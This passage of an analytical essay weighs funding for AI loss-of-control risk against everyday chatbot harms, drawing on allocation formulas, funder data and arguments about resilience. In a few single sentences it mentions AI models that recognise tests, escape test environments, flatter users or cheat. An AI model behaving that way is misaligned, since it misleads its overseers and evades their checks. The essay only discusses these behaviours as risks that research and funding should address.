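The result is easy to reverse. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the extra $1 million prevents 41 deaths from loss of control. The two uses of the money do equal good at a chance of about 0.24 per cent, which is well within the range of expert disagreement. The missing figure for total spending on reducing everyday harm matters just as much. If that spending is already $500 million a year instead of $100 million, another $1 million prevents the equivalent of only 2 deaths.

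Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, because it requires forecasting the results of work that nobody has done yet. Its range may be limited, though. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that anyone who thinks one problem is 100 times as tractable as another is making a very strong claim. They must believe that the first is unusually easy, that the second has no feasible plan, or that returns to spending follow an unusual pattern. Some people do believe that nobody has a feasible plan for controlling superintelligence. A difference of 100 times or more would be consistent with that belief, but they would still need to argue for it.

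### Dividing a budget

The formula describes the next dollar. For a whole budget, one also needs to know how quickly the benefits tail off. A common assumption is that they grow with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million then helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million:

total benefit = a × ln(spending on the first problem) + b × ln(spending on the second)

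The weights a and b combine scale and tractability. An extra dollar on the first problem adds a divided by what people already spend on it, and likewise for b and the second. The best split makes these two amounts equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would do more good. The first problem's share is then:

a ÷ (a + b)

If one problem has nine times the weight of another, it should get $90 million of a $100 million budget and the other $10 million. The weights in the table above come to 820 for loss of control and 100 for everyday harm, so everyday harm should receive about 11 per cent of the combined spending of $2.1 billion a year, or about $230 million. That is more than twice what it gets in the example. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent, its share would fall to 1.2 per cent, or about $25 million.

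These are shares of total spending, so a small donor shouldn't split a donation the same way. Someone with $10,000 does the most good by giving all of it to whichever problem's current share is further below its best share.

The rule fails if a problem needs a minimum sum. Suppose the only useful project on the second problem is a $20 million study that follows chatbot users for years. The $10 million that the rule allots would achieve nothing. Cutting funding for the first problem from $100 million to $80 million would reduce its benefit by 9 × ln(100 ÷ 80), or about 2 units. The study is worth funding if it would do more good than that. Otherwise, the first problem should get all $100 million.

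The logarithmic model also fails when money cannot reduce a problem. Such a problem should have a weight of zero, however terrible it is. But researchers may find an approach that works, so it can be sensible to fund the search even when no existing project looks promising. The logarithm also makes the first dollar spent on any problem almost infinitely valuable, which guarantees every problem a share. In reality the first dollar often achieves very little, and a donor could reasonably give nothing to a problem with a small weight.

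A field may also be short of staff rather than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same claim. Manifund's 13 funders have about 140 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million in grants expected this year. Both sources are trying to recruit, but this ratio makes their claim believable. Someone who could judge such grants well might therefore do more good by taking one of those jobs than by donating.

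### Acting early and learning quickly

A good reason to start work on loss of control before the evidence is complete is that nobody could use the lessons of a permanent loss. By contrast, a company that regrets delaying a chatbot safeguard can introduce it the following year. People may have died because of the delay, and their deaths are as irreversible for them as deaths in a catastrophe, but others can still learn from the mistake.

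Coefficient Giving adds that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The case for giving early is weaker if very powerful AI is decades away, because later donors would know more about which methods work. These grants also commit large sums to ideas that nobody can yet test on the systems that matter.

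One advantage of working on everyday harm is that it happens often enough for people to measure what reduces it. Suppose a company has $50 million to spend on one of two safeguards. With the full budget, one would prevent 1,000 serious cases and the other none, but nobody knows which. Picking one at random would prevent 500 cases on average. If the company first spends $5 million on a trial that identifies the better safeguard, the remaining money can still prevent about 900.

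Wellcome, a health research charity, is paying £9.3 million for ten projects of this kind on social media in Britain. They will compare young people's mental health before and after limits for under-16s take effect (EconoTimes, *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children*, 2026). The projects should involve more than 300,000 people, enough to detect much rarer effects than the existing chatbot trials could. A comparison over time can still mislead if something else changes in the same months, such as how many teenagers use chatbots.

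Loss of control offers only indirect feedback, mostly from tests that a model may recognise as tests.

### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

Both fields spend much of their effort on changing AI models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broader set of defences, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from damage caused by AI, for instance by fixing vulnerable software quickly or keeping hospitals running when their computers fail.

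They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so perfectly aligning one company's model would not stop a criminal from using another's. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release models without safeguards, that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from others, and that thieves could steal a model. Safeguards also can't easily separate good uses from bad ones, since attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in programs.

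The neglect also has a plausible explanation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and give little attention to how institutions would respond together if prevention failed. Whoever pays for such preparation bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so too few pay. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance who will do what. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, even though much of it requires no new powers over AI companies.

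The claim that resilience is the *most* neglected defence is harder to establish. Kapoor and colleagues made it while launching a non-profit that will work on resilience. Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity, part of which is resilience, rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, though this is still small compared with its spending on AI safety. A lot of resilience work goes by older names, such as public health and cybersecurity, and if that work is counted, resilience could easily be the best-funded defence. The claim is more convincing when limited to preparations for AI.

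The deeper disagreement is about what AI will become. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping its control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies can absorb most shocks and improve their defences after each one. If AI can take control permanently, resilience helps only before that happens, by making networks harder to seize or giving people more time to react. There is still a strong case for spending more on resilience, because it would help against criminals, faulty agents and ordinary accidents whichever view is correct.

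### Dividing money between moral outlooks

The weights in the allocation rule depend on values as well as facts. Someone who counts future generations may consider loss of control a million times as important as everyday harm, while someone who gives priority to people suffering now may consider everyday harm more important.

A funder who is unsure which outlook is right could average the two, but the outlook with the larger numbers would usually determine the result. Suppose a grant on loss of control does a million units of good under the first outlook, and a grant on everyday harm does ten units under the second. Even if the funder is 99 per cent sure of the second outlook, the first contributes 10,000 units to the average and the second about 10, so all the money would go to loss of control.

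The alternative is to divide the budget among the outlooks according to the funder's confidence in each, and to spend each share on that outlook's priorities. A funder who is 60 per cent confident in the first outlook would allocate $60 million of a $100 million budget to its priorities, however large the estimated benefits are under that outlook. Coefficient Giving has long done something similar, which it calls worldview diversification. Alongside AI safety, it funds global health and farm animal welfare, and it is increasing its giving to both this year.

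The result of splitting resources among outlooks depends on how one counts them, because two slightly different versions of longtermism might get one share or two. Splitting can also leave both sides worse off than a bargain would, if each has a project that takes few resources and that the other values highly. But it keeps the whole allocation from depending on a single uncertain assumption about the far future.

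The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, tried a version of this in 2026. It divided its main round into three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness, with different people recommending grants in each. It had expected the Freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but its recommendations came to $31.2 million, compared with $13.5 million for Main and $8 million for Fairness, according to Manifund. The funders evidently did not fix each outlook's share in advance. Most of the fund's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, so the tracks probably did more to divide money between outlooks than between the two risks.

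Loi and colleagues would object to calculations of this kind because they think the precise numbers hide ignorance, and they would put rights first. AlgorithmWatch instead assesses how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and wants those people to help set priorities. Under this approach, a chatbot that harms teenagers would be unacceptable even without an estimate of how many deaths it causes. The approach is less helpful to a funder choosing between two projects that would each protect somebody's rights, because the funder still has to judge roughly how many people each would help.

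### Who is deciding?

A product team at an AI company should usually start with everyday harm. The team controls the assistant's memory, alerts and default settings, it can test a change on real users within weeks, and a fix reaches everyone who uses the product. The team may also have caused the harm. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), OpenAI accepts that keeping young people safe should not be mainly the job of parents or young people themselves.

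The same company's alignment researchers, by contrast, would usually do more good by continuing to work on loss of control, especially on training methods that reduce both flattery and cheating. Few people have their expertise, while many more could improve a chatbot's replies to someone in distress. The case for moving away from loss of control is stronger if their employer ignores their findings.

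Where a regulator can direct its effort depends largely on its legal powers. Britain's medicines agency, the MHRA, is setting up a scheme to explore how to evaluate the safety of digital mental health tools (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026), but it has no authority over how companies test agents. Regulators with wider powers can demand data, which researchers cannot. They could order companies to report how many accounts the worst conversations come from, and to report every escape from a test environment. The first order would replace one of the largest guesses about everyday harm, and the second would do the same for loss of control.

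A philanthropic funder has the most freedom to follow the formula, and should look for gaps that larger funders leave. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it can typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as extra AI safety grants from Good Ventures, its main source of money, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some groups. This is a sales pitch to donors, but the reason is plausible. Research on assistants has a similar gap, since the $5 million and the $2 million both come from companies that sell assistants. Independent money would be worth more there than the same sum from a company, because readers would have less reason to doubt the results.

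Clinicians and parents can do very little about loss of control beyond voting and campaigning, but they can notice when a particular person is in trouble. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in one American state, and more than half already used chatbots. Two to four pupils in a typical classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. According to SmarterArticles, Prinstein said they were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". A doctor who already asks a teenager about sleep and alcohol could add a question about chatbots, which would take about a minute.
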